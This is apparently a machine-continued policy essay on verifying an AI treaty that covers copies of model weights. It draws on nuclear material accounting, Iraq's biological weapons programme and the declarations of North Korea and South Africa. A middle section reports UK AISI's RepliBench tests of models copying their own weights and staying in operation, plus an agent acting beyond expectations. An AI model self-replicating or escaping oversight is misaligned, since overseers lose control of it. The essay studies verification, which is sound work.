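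An inspector learns much less from a hash that doesn't match. The file might hold an unrelated model, or the declared one with its last weight rounded differently. In many networks, a developer can reorder the units within a layer, along with their weights, and get the same outputs apart from rounding errors. For a layer of 4,096 units, the number of possible orderings has about 13,000 digits, and almost every ordering would give the file a new hash without changing what the model does.

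Developers also alter models for ordinary commercial reasons, and each common method raises its own difficulty for an inspector.

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer bits. Cutting storage from two bytes per weight to half a byte shrinks a two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, often with only a modest loss of quality. Nearly every stored number changes, so the model's hash changes too. If the facility kept its accounts in bytes, they would show a shortfall of 1.5 terabytes even though nobody had taken anything.

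Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts an existing model's weights for a new purpose. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can easily and cheaply remove a model's guardrails this way, so the new model can differ from the original in exactly the respect a treaty is meant to control. Developers often save the changes in a small add-on file and leave the original weights alone. An inspector who hashed the original weights would get a match, even though the model that users reach behaves differently.

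Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two versions that share an ancestor. When a facility mixes batches of plutonium, which the IAEA calls rebatching, accountants record a decrease in the old batches equal to the increase in the new one. Merging models leaves both originals intact, so there is no decrease to record.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another one. The developer needs enough of those outputs, but doesn't need the original model's weights. The new model can have a different size, a different design and entirely different weights. In July 2026, as Lawfare reported, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of "large scale distillation against U.S. models". The allegation comes from one side in a commercial and political rivalry, but if it is accurate, much of what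 made the American models valuable could have left the country without anyone copying their weights.

A treaty could define a model by its exact file, by its descent or by what it can do. Inspectors could easily test for the exact file, but a holder could escape the rule by changing one weight. A definition by descent would cover compressed, further-trained and merged versions, and perhaps distilled ones, but inspectors can't generally establish a file's descent from its weights alone. A definition by ability would cover all of these, as well as models that others had trained independently, but it would depend on tests of what models can do, a field that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as still in its early stages.

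Existing rules count training computation rather than copies of a model, and the figures come from the developers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU, the United States or Britain has an independent technical way to check these figures, or to detect developers who stay under a threshold by fine-tuning or distillation.

### Who might make the copy

Most security work on copying focuses on outside thieves. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in 2024 that the weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, so anyone who steals them gets the benefit of all that investment. RAND's study covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states and identifies 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote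 the study.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how behind them is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Defenders therefore have fewer places to guard when protecting weights, but a copy is no easier to notice afterwards.

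Employees already have some of the access that an outside thief has to gain. Underhill (2026) reports in *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* that an American court convicted an engineer of stealing thousands of confidential AI documents, which prosecutors said he used to support a startup in China. Underhill doesn't mention weights, but the case suggests that investigators can reconstruct copying by an insider when the employer is the victim and wants the culprit caught.

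The model might also copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests for this with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the stages a model would have to complete: obtaining its weights and computing power, installing itself there and staying in operation. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two frontier models had passed 60 per cent.

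Those figures measure success on separate component tasks, so they don't mean that a model has a 60 per cent chance of escaping. UK AISI explains in its account of the method that it also uses simulated versions of outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where possible. A real attempt would need several steps to succeed in sequence without detection. With four independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. The models were also weaker at the later stages than at obtaining computing power and money. The institute concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

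That conclusion covers models released up to October 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that an agent it was testing had acted in the real world to an extent the institute hadn't anticipated, partly because of how the test was set up. The incident didn't concern copying weights, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2025 finding about real-world conditions.

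### Why the lawful holder is the hard case

The remaining copier is the state that holds the model lawfully, or a company acting on its instructions. The state and the inspectors both want to stop the other three. A government that has paid for a frontier model, or depends on one, has its own reasons to keep out thieves, watch its employees and stop the model from copying itself, so its security staff will do much of the inspectors' work even without a treaty.

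When a state makes the copy, the staff who control the machines and write the logs work for it. Nobody has to break in, so there may be no intrusion to discover. Scher and Thiergart accordingly treat well-resourced states as the main threat in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They point out that rules on how a state uses a model require monitoring every copy in use. Strong security around the weights would help, provided that the state doesn't control that security alone.

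Routine copying also makes it easier for the state to hide an illicit copy. A real data centre would have far more copies to track than the ten drives in the example. If sixteen chips can hold one copy of a model, a data centre with 16,000 chips serving it to the public holds a thousand working copies. Its engineers also keep backups and reload the weights whenever a machine fails. Even with a perfect record of every copy, inspectors would still have to identify the one that went somewhere it shouldn't have. A comparable plutonium plant would legitimately make and destroy plutonium all day, in amounts far larger than the amount of concern.

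A hidden copy is a violation only if the treaty forbids it. A state that may use a model freely gains little from an extra copy, except as a safeguard against later restrictions. If a developer has published the weights, inspectors no longer have a single lawful holder to inspect. Hidden copies are most serious when an agreement requires a state to delete a model, keep it in one place or use it only under supervision, because a copy then lets the state keep what it promised to give up.

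Nuclear safeguards also treat the state as the party under inspection, and their definition of diversion helps when that state is uncooperative. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". If plutonium is missing, the state therefore has to explain the shortfall, even if inspectors haven't found a bomb or proved that anyone intended to build one. Copying a model leaves every declared copy in place, so inspectors find no shortfall for the state to explain.

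## Biological agents and weapon designs: earlier cases without a balance

Arms control negotiators faced a similar difficulty with biological weapons long before anyone proposed inspecting AI. If a thief takes a few drops of a bacterial culture, the remaining bacteria soon replace what was lost. The Arms Control Association's *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens* notes that people can track fissile material by quantity, whereas inventories of pathogens are unreliable because pathogens reproduce.

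### Why quantity limits mean little for bacteria

Suppose a treaty let each laboratory keep one gram of a bacterium for vaccine research. If the culture doubled every hour, it would reach a tonne after 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Cutting the allowance to a milligram would add ten doublings, or ten hours. In practice, growth stops when the bacteria run out of nutrients or space, so a violator would also need large tanks and a lot of nutrients. But those needs depend on how much the violator wants to make, and hardly at all on the size of the starting culture.

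The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, sets no numerical limit. Its first article bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory's work is for, which is harder than weighing a canister. A War on the Rocks essay on monitoring AI draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biotechnology with missile silos. A silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A U.S. House hearing on the subject opened with the question of whether any inspection system would be "more than a temporary nuisance to a determined violator".

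### Why the Convention has no inspectors

The Convention has no verification measures and no equivalent of the IAEA. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add some in 1995. Brugger reports in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text in March 2001. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the text even with changes. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, criticises the American decision and reports that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement.

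Part of the American objection was technical. In the statement, reproduced in the State Department's Washington File (2001), Mahley said that the traditional approach had worked well for many other weapons but was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". Mahley (1994) had already insisted in an earlier speech to the treaty's members, *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley*, that compliance measures must fit the unique features of each weapon.

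The other objections were political. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, lists risks to American preparations against biological attack, to sensitive commercial information and to multilateral export controls. A drug company that opens its plant to foreign inspectors may reveal how it makes its products, and a military laboratory that develops vaccines may reveal which agents its country can't yet defend against. Washington feared the protocol would weaken the export controls, through which supplier states agree on which equipment and cultures to withhold from suspect buyers.

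Bacteria's ability to multiply contributed to some of these objections more than others. Commercial secrecy alone can't explain the failure, because the United States had accepted inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Inspectors can measure a declared stock of nerve agent and watch its owner destroy it, and the stock doesn't grow back. For bacteria, inspectors have to look at strains, equipment and research, which are what companies and defence laboratories most want to hide. The essay in War on the Rocks reaches a similar view, that ordinary politics helped defeat the protocol and the nature of the technology made the politics harder. The quarrel over export controls had little to do with bacteria multiplying. Most negotiating states wanted inspections even without a balance of material, so the lack of a balance did not by itself rule out a verification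 body.

### Iraq's growth medium

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. For four years Iraq maintained that it had run only a small biological research programme, which had ten staff and produced ten papers. UNSCOM could not have tested this claim by counting bacteria. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, it reviewed everything it knew and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow microbes) that Iraq had acquired.

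The inspectors soon found a large discrepancy, which they described in an April 1995 report attached to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). In 1988 an Iraqi state import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. Hospitals normally buy medium in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order also left out the types that hospitals used most.

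Inspectors located about 22 tonnes, leaving some 17 missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. But no medium had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost theirs, although Iraq still had tonnes in good condition. Iraq then produced supporting documents, which it later admitted it had "recreated". UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used part of the medium to make biological agents. At least two Security Council members had begun pressing to end trade sanctions in March 1995, and according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, the evidence convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

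On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive purposes, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel Hassan, a general who had long supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq told UNSCOM that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with these agents. UNSCOM's October report, published in a second *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1995), lists the amounts Iraq then declared: at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a fungal poison.

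The growth medium therefore helped prompt Iraq's first admission, five weeks before the general defected. It was probably not the only cause, since Iraq had offered to address the biological question if the prospects for lifting sanctions improved. Inspectors learned about the filled weapons only after the defection.

### A balance that closed too well

Once Iraq had admitted the programme, it had to explain where the medium had gone. UNSCOM's final accounting, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), gives Iraq's figures for the four main types. Added together, they come to 32,160 kilograms acquired, 13,213 used to make agents, 923 lost or wasted and 18,023 left in 1991. On these figures, MUF is:

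32,160 − 13,213 − 923 − 18,023 = 1 kilogram

Even a well-run plutonium store would be unlikely to have a balance this exact, and UNSCOM did not believe it. Iraq had no records for most of the production. It had estimated how much agent it made and calculated from that how much medium it had used. Its claimed losses included 705 kilograms of peptone, one of the four types of medium, most of it supposedly stolen from a school where staff had stored it during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that nobody had stored any medium there, and thought Iraq had apparently chosen the figure to bring the balance to zero. Iraq had no evidence for its losses of the other three types, but they were much smaller and UNSCOM did not find them unreasonable.

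UNSCOM described the quantity of imported growth medium as the only fixed point in the equation. It had independently confirmed the four largest orders and knew of at least 600 kilograms more that Iraq had not declared. The amount destroyed was much less certain. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 22 tonnes of medium in 1996, but Iraq had already opened many of the containers, some labels were wrong, and part of the medium had probably come from outside the weapons programme. For peptone, the inspectors' estimates of the amount destroyed ranged from 200 to 470 kilograms, depending on which labels they trusted.

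UNSCOM could therefore calculate only the minimum amount of medium still missing, about 2.2 tonnes across the four types. This was far less than the 1995 figure of 17 tonnes, mainly because Iraq now attributed most of the missing medium to agent production. But the missing yeast extract alone would have been enough to make more than three times the anthrax that Iraq had declared. UNSCOM concluded that it could not verify any part of the balance.

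That conclusion affected American policy. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report, describes how an American intelligence estimate relied on UNSCOM's unresolved accounts and repeated its view that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it claimed. Searchers found no stockpile of biological weapons after the 2003 invasion. The missing medium had been good evidence that Iraq once made biological agents, but it could not show whether any still existed. Some of the shortfall may have come from poor records or undocumented destruction.

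### What inspectors can learn from a conserved input

UNSCOM made progress because bacteria use up the medium they grow on. If growing a litre of agent takes at least m kilograms of medium, then M missing kilograms could have produced at most M/m litres. Inspectors can calculate this maximum without finding any of the agent, and the owner can't raise it by growing more bacteria from the same seed culture. Inspectors can therefore estimate the maximum amount of a product that multiplies by accounting for something its production consumes.

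Iraq was a favourable case for verification in several respects. Foreign suppliers held records of the largest orders, which Iraq could not alter, although UNSCOM had no reliable figures for growth medium that Iraq bought locally. Iraq's legitimate demand for medium was tiny, whereas in a country with a large vaccine industry 17 tonnes might have passed for ordinary use. The inspectors also had exceptional powers over a defeated state under sanctions. Even so, they discovered the imports about six years later, almost four years after Iraq had deployed its filled weapons.

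To detect a revived programme, UNSCOM monitored growth medium, tagged equipment such as fermenters and dryers, installed cameras and inspected sites, often without notice. Its October 1995 list of 79 sites included 35 research and university sites, 8 diagnostic laboratories and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. In April 1995, UNSCOM had warned that Iraq's incomplete disclosures left it unsure whether it was monitoring every site that mattered.

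Proposals to account for AI chips also track an input. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes checks that a data centre's declared work adds up to its expected capacity. Training a model uses up computing time, much as growing bacteria uses up growth medium. But a second tank of bacteria needs as much medium as the first, while a second copy of a model needs no second training run. Accounting for the input can therefore limit how many new models a state trains, but not how many copies it makes of each.

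### Weapon designs and material

A nuclear weapon design is also information, so anyone with access to the drawings can copy them and leave the originals in place. After South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could account for its uranium but could not rule out hidden drawings. Libya bought warhead drawings from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan and surrendered them when it abandoned its weapons programme. Swiss authorities later destroyed computer files of weapon designs that they had seized from suppliers in the same network, but nobody could establish how many other copies there were.

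Safeguards could work despite this because nobody can build a nuclear weapon from a design without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Libya had the drawings but had not made the material. By accounting for the material, inspectors also limited what anyone could do with a stolen design.

| Case | What multiplies | What stays scarce | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in a store | Nothing | Plutonium | The plutonium |
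| Iraq's biological weapons | Bacteria | Bulk growth medium and large fermenters | Imports and stocks of medium, tagged equipment |
| Nuclear weapon designs | Drawings and files | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | The material, not the designs |
| AI models | Weights | AI chips | Chips and their use, in current proposals |

Biological weapons lack this protection, because most of the microbes occur in nature. Know-how therefore matters more, and inspectors can't account for it either. UNSCOM's accounts did not cover know-how in depth, and UNSCOM warned in the 1999 United Nations report that Iraq still had the industry and knowledge to produce biological agents quickly and in volume. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* predicts that governments will struggle to keep such weapons from other states by controlling materials or knowledge.

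### Skill that fades and skill stored in a file

Know-how may fade, however. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995, partly from interviews with American weapon designers, that much of the skill of building nuclear weapons is tacit. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working alongside others and can't fully write down, such as a designer's sense of which calculations to trust. If one generation of designers stopped work without training the next, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, a country could lose the ability to build the weapons and would have to reinvent much of it.

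Some evidence suggests that a lack of practical know-how delays weapons programmes. American government auditors reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons complex had struggled to remake a material for an ageing warhead because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had left. The work eventually succeeded, but the lost knowledge caused delay and expense. Iraq's history is consistent with a delay of a few years. By Iraq's own account, a biological weapons institute founded in the mid-1970s achieved little and closed in 1978, while a new group that began with literature studies in 1985 was helping to fill weapons by the end of 1990. Poor management and equipment also held back the earlier effort, so lack of skill can explain only part of the difference.

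Model weights have much less of this protection, because training stores the skill in the file. A copy left on a drive for ten years will compute the same outputs as when it was made, as long as the drive stays readable. Setting up the chips and software still takes partly tacit skill, but engineers can learn much of it from public tools, and a state that trained the model will already employ people who have it. The copy may be weak compared with newer models, but it will still have the capabilities that led to its restriction.

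Training a new frontier model takes skill closer to a weapon designer's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observed in a RAND study that much of it exists in conversations and people's memories. A long halt to training could erode that skill as teams disperse, which would make a ban on new models somewhat easier to sustain, but it would not make a hidden copy of an existing model any less capable. The holder would not need anything as hard to obtain as plutonium to use the copy. Ten to twenty chips might be enough, and companies buy far more than that for ordinary business.

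## Declaring existing models when a treaty begins

A material balance starts from the inspected state's initial report, which lists its nuclear material when its safeguards agreement begins. Suppose a state owns 508 kilograms of plutonium, hides 8 and reports 500. Inspectors find exactly 500, and every later balance also closes because the hidden plutonium was never recorded.

A state's initial report of its nuclear material is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs in it. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what the state shows them, but to test completeness they need evidence from elsewhere, such as the residues and records of past production. A treaty covering existing AI models would also need a first declaration, which would have to pass the same tests. In the early 1990s the IAEA had to judge the completeness of declarations by North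 Korea, South Africa and Iraq, and the available evidence differed greatly among the three.

### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

North Korea sent its initial report in May 1992. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) states that North Korea presented less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted the material from damaged fuel rods in a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste.

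Plutonium and waste from one reprocessing campaign come out of the same dissolved fuel, so both should contain plutonium isotopes in the same proportions. Those proportions also indicate how long the fuel was in the reactor, because longer irradiation produces more plutonium-240. Analysts can also date the separation by measuring americium, because reprocessing removes what has built up and plutonium-241 then decays into more at about 5 per cent a year.

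The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the irradiation history North Korea had declared for the fuel. Fischer writes that the analyses revealed several reprocessing campaigns, which implied that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had reported. The agency couldn't tell how much more, and in January 1993 it told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium of "grams or kilograms". A few grams would have had no military use, but several kilograms might have been enough for a bomb.

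More waste samples might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two structures of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste. North Korea had left them out of its report and camouflaged them with planted trees and other cover. The IAEA asked to sample both sites, but North Korea refused, saying that they were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

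Inspectors also wanted to check the fuel still in the reactor by setting aside certain rods during unloading and measuring them later (IAEA, *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic*, 1994). North Korea said this was the reactor's first core. If so, its irradiation would match the reactor's whole operating history, whereas fuel that had replaced a secretly unloaded core would show less. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel without the requested selection of rods, and within weeks the check was no longer possible. Thirty years after the initial report, the IAEA (2022) had still not been able to verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete.

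In 1994 inspectors were reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the fuel after North Korea removed it from the reactor, because they had seals and cameras on it, but they did not have the same assurance about the period before their monitoring began. Fischer concludes that the United States was willing to tolerate uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation. The American–North Korean deal of October 1994 therefore froze the plants and postponed the full check of North Korea's initial report for at least five years. An AI treaty could make the same compromise by stopping new training and tolerating doubt about existing models. In North Korea, however, the output of one small reactor limited how much plutonium could have been separated.

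### South Africa's old records

South Africa's safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September 1991. The country had already built and dismantled six nuclear weapons but did not tell the inspectors. They had to establish whether its enrichment plants had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared.

Enrichment splits uranium into an enriched stream and a depleted one, so all the uranium-235 that enters a plant should come out in one of the two. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the team calculated this balance for both enrichment plants and found an apparent discrepancy at each. The operators had measured the enriched uranium with some care, but they had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which was worth little to them and made up a large part of the balance.

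The team therefore turned to other records. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The team compared the electricity consumption of the pilot plant, which produced the highly enriched uranium, with the plant's operating times and its registers of feed and product. These records agreed with each other and with the declared output over 15 years. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, only these surviving records made it possible to assess completeness. In 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

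On 24 March 1993 the South African president announced that the weapons had existed. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the team then examined many thousands of operating records, interviewed senior staff of the weapons programme and greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The team also compared the declared uranium with what the plant could have produced, given its design and operational problems. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) notes that these problems had kept output below expectations. A state that wanted to hide uranium could exaggerate such problems, so the team had to check the records of shutdowns and chemical losses.

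South Africa's 1992 inventory passed the test of completeness even though the country was concealing what the uranium had been for. Technicians had removed the uranium from weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian stock ten days before the agreement began, so inspectors could count it without knowing that it had come from bombs. If South Africa had held AI models instead, inspectors could not have concluded from the copies in the civilian stock that the military had kept none.

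Some uncertainty about the uranium remained. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated a month after the IAEA's report that South Africa held 731 kilograms, give or take 24, of roughly 90 per cent enriched uranium, with an additional discrepancy large enough for two bombs. The IAEA thought the remaining gap at the pilot plant was within the normal uncertainty of such records. Both views can be right, because a gap that measurement error could explain doesn't show whether any uranium was hidden. South Africa also gave inspectors access to every site they asked to visit, which was a further reason to believe its declaration.

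### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq's omissions were much larger and included whole sites and a complete method of enrichment. In 1991, during the second inspection after the Gulf War, Iraqi personnel removed equipment although the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. The IAEA team took photographs that strengthened its suspicion, and it concluded that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by mass. Before the inspections, national governments held what little information existed about Iraq's hidden activities.

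Iraq then corrected its account mostly under pressure. It described its Al Atheer site as a materials plant until 21 October 1991, when, according to FAS, it admitted that the site had also been used to design weapons. The IAEA had long believed that Iraq's centrifuge programme had been at Rashdiya, in the suburbs of Baghdad, and not at the declared site, but Iraq confirmed this only after General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995.

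According to a text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the IAEA's authority to check that a state's declaration is complete comes from the ordinary safeguards agreement, but that agreement gives it limited tools. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provides more. A state with such a protocol reports on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and the buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Accepting a protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes.

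These wider declarations help inspectors judge whether a state has declared everything, because a state that hides an enrichment plant must now also make false statements about the factory that made the plant's parts and the laboratory that developed it. Inspectors can compare each statement with trade records, satellite images and samples. An AI treaty could similarly ask states to declare chips, data centres, large cloud contracts and research teams along with the models.

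Even very intrusive inspections in Iraq left gaps in what inspectors knew about the country's nuclear know-how. According to a later document reproduced by the Acronym Institute, no key nuclear disarmament issues remained open by December 1998, but the IAEA was still uncertain how far Iraq had progressed in designing weapons and developing centrifuges, because documents were missing.

### A record in the reactor's graphite

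Physicists have developed ways to reconstruct past production from the plants themselves. The physicist Steve Fetter described several in 1993 under the name nuclear archaeology. The best-known method applies to reactors like North Korea's, which use blocks of graphite to slow neutrons. Operators replace the fuel, but the graphite normally stays for the life of the reactor.

Graphite contains traces of other elements, including titanium. When a titanium-48 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes titanium-49. Natural titanium contains nearly 14 times as much titanium-48 as titanium-49, so converting 1 per cent of the titanium-48 raises the amount of titanium-49 by nearly 14 per cent, which a laboratory can easily measure. The analyst compares two isotopes of the same element, so the result hardly depends on how much titanium the block originally contained.

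Inspectors would drill samples from many parts of the core and use the isotope ratios to calculate how many neutrons had passed through each part. They would then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate from those totals how much plutonium it had made, since the reactor's neutrons also turned uranium in the fuel into plutonium. Subtracting the plutonium still in stored fuel would give an estimate of how much the state had separated.

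Under good conditions, the total is probably accurate to within a few per cent. A 4 per cent error for a small reactor that had produced 40 kilograms of plutonium would be 1.6 kilograms, well below a significant quantity. For a state that had made 100 tonnes, the same percentage error would be 4 tonnes, or 500 significant quantities. In 1996 the United States reported that it had produced or acquired about 111 tonnes of plutonium, and that its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than its measured stock. Records and physics can therefore support a fairly complete declaration from a small programme, but in a large one they could miss enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs.

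### What a declaration of models would contain

A declaration would first have to say which models it covered. The easiest criterion to write down is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement that would halt AI development by limiting computation, counts between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025. A state could easily list that many. But training computation becomes a weaker guide to a model's abilities as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained two years earlier with nine times as many.

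The treaty could instead cover every model that passed certain tests, such as whether it could help design a weapon, but holders might have reason to make their models fail. A sensible rule would cover any model that met either criterion, because computation records would still identify a large model whose holder had understated its abilities.

Each covered model would need several entries:

| Entry | What the holder would report | What a verifier could check |
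|---|---|---|
| Model | Training dates, computation, size and test results | Whether chip records fit the computation, and whether tests give the same results |
| Checkpoints | Versions saved during training, and which ones remain | Whether storage records fit the length of the run |
| Derived models | The parent model, the method and the extra computation | Whether the model plausibly came from that parent, and whether further training stayed within limits |
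| Copies | Working copies and backups, with their purposes | Whether the chips and drives at a site could hold them |
| Locations | Data centres, backup stores and offline media | Whether the files are there, and whether other sites received large transfers |
| Holders | Companies, agencies and contractors with access | Whether contracts, access lists and staff accounts agree |

Checkpoints are copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 360 of them. A checkpoint from the last day may be almost as capable as the finished model, so a declaration that listed only finished models could be correct and still omit a model that is nearly as useful. Early checkpoints matter much less. The treaty could require holders to declare every checkpoint from, say, the last tenth of a run,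 and any earlier one they had trained further.

The most useful information to declare about a derived model is which model it came from. If a company reports that it made a small model by distilling a large one, inspectors can ask for the large model's outputs used in training and the chip records of the small model's training run. Declaring every minor variant would overwhelm both sides, since a company may fine-tune a model thousands of times for customers. Requiring a declaration only when the added computation or the change in test results passes a threshold would keep the list manageable, but it would miss fine-tuning that takes little computation and removes a model's safeguards.

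The number of copies of a model changes whenever a data centre adds or removes machines running it. A count taken when the treaty began would be out of date within a day, so holders would have to report a range for each site. Nobody could list the holders of an open-weight model, so its declaration would record only that the developer had published it.

File hashes would show whether a particular copy was on the list, but not whether the list was complete. A list of locations would also help thieves, so states would probably exchange it in confidence. The American–Soviet START treaty of 1991 handled the coordinates of strategic weapons through a classified agreement.

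### Evidence that nothing is missing

Evidence about an omitted model could come from the people who trained it. The draft agreement estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could interview a large share of either group about which training runs they had worked on. A secret run would have needed some of these people, and they would have to give consistent false answers about months of work.

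Interviews would reveal much less about copies. One administrator can copy a model in secret, so the researchers who trained it could truthfully say they knew of no undeclared version. Inspectors would need that administrator, or someone who had seen the transfer, to come forward.

The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would encourage whistleblowers with rewards and protection. It would void confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting violations and require member states to offer asylum to them and their families. These provisions would probably work better in a company where many employees knew about an omission than in a military unit where only five people knew. A declaration of existing models would also help whistleblowers, because an employee who knew of a secret model could point to a false statement by the state.

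Research papers, release notes and the scores that companies publish for their models would show that a model existed by a certain date. For models that companies sell, so would customers' invoices and the version names in software services. Inspectors could search these records without the state's permission and ask about any model missing from the declaration. But models that a company or an army uses only internally may leave no such records, and a state would find these easiest to omit.

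Intelligence services could help by locating data centres and intercepting messages about projects. Satellites can detect a large building with heavy power use, as they detected North Korea's waste stores, but they can't show which files a computer holds. A foreign government with an agent inside a laboratory might know, but might not share the information for fear of exposing the agent. Under the treaty draft, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an international authority's request, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. These searches could catch a truck full of chips, but a holder would have plenty of time to send a model elsewhere over a network or erase the drive.

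### A reconstruction with numbers

Computing records offer the closest counterpart to South Africa's electricity data. Suppose a developer had 100,000 AI chips throughout the year before the treaty began, or 876 million chip-hours. Inspectors use schedules, bills and logs to estimate how the developer used them. All the figures here are invented, but plausible:

| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours | Uncertainty (one sigma) |
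|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400 | 20 |
| Declared training runs | 250 | 5 |
| Small experiments | 120 | 18 |
| Idle time, repairs and failures | 88 | 13 |
| Total | 858 | 30 |

The total uncertainty is √(20² + 5² + 18² + 13²), or about 30 million chip-hours. The records leave 18 million chip-hours unexplained, which is well within that uncertainty. Inspectors would therefore have no reason to accuse the developer of hiding anything.

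The unexplained 18 million chip-hours could be enough to train six models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Training R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, the rate the draft agreement gives for Nvidia's H100 chip, and training achieves 40 per cent of that rate, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training R1 would therefore use about 2.8 million chip-hours.

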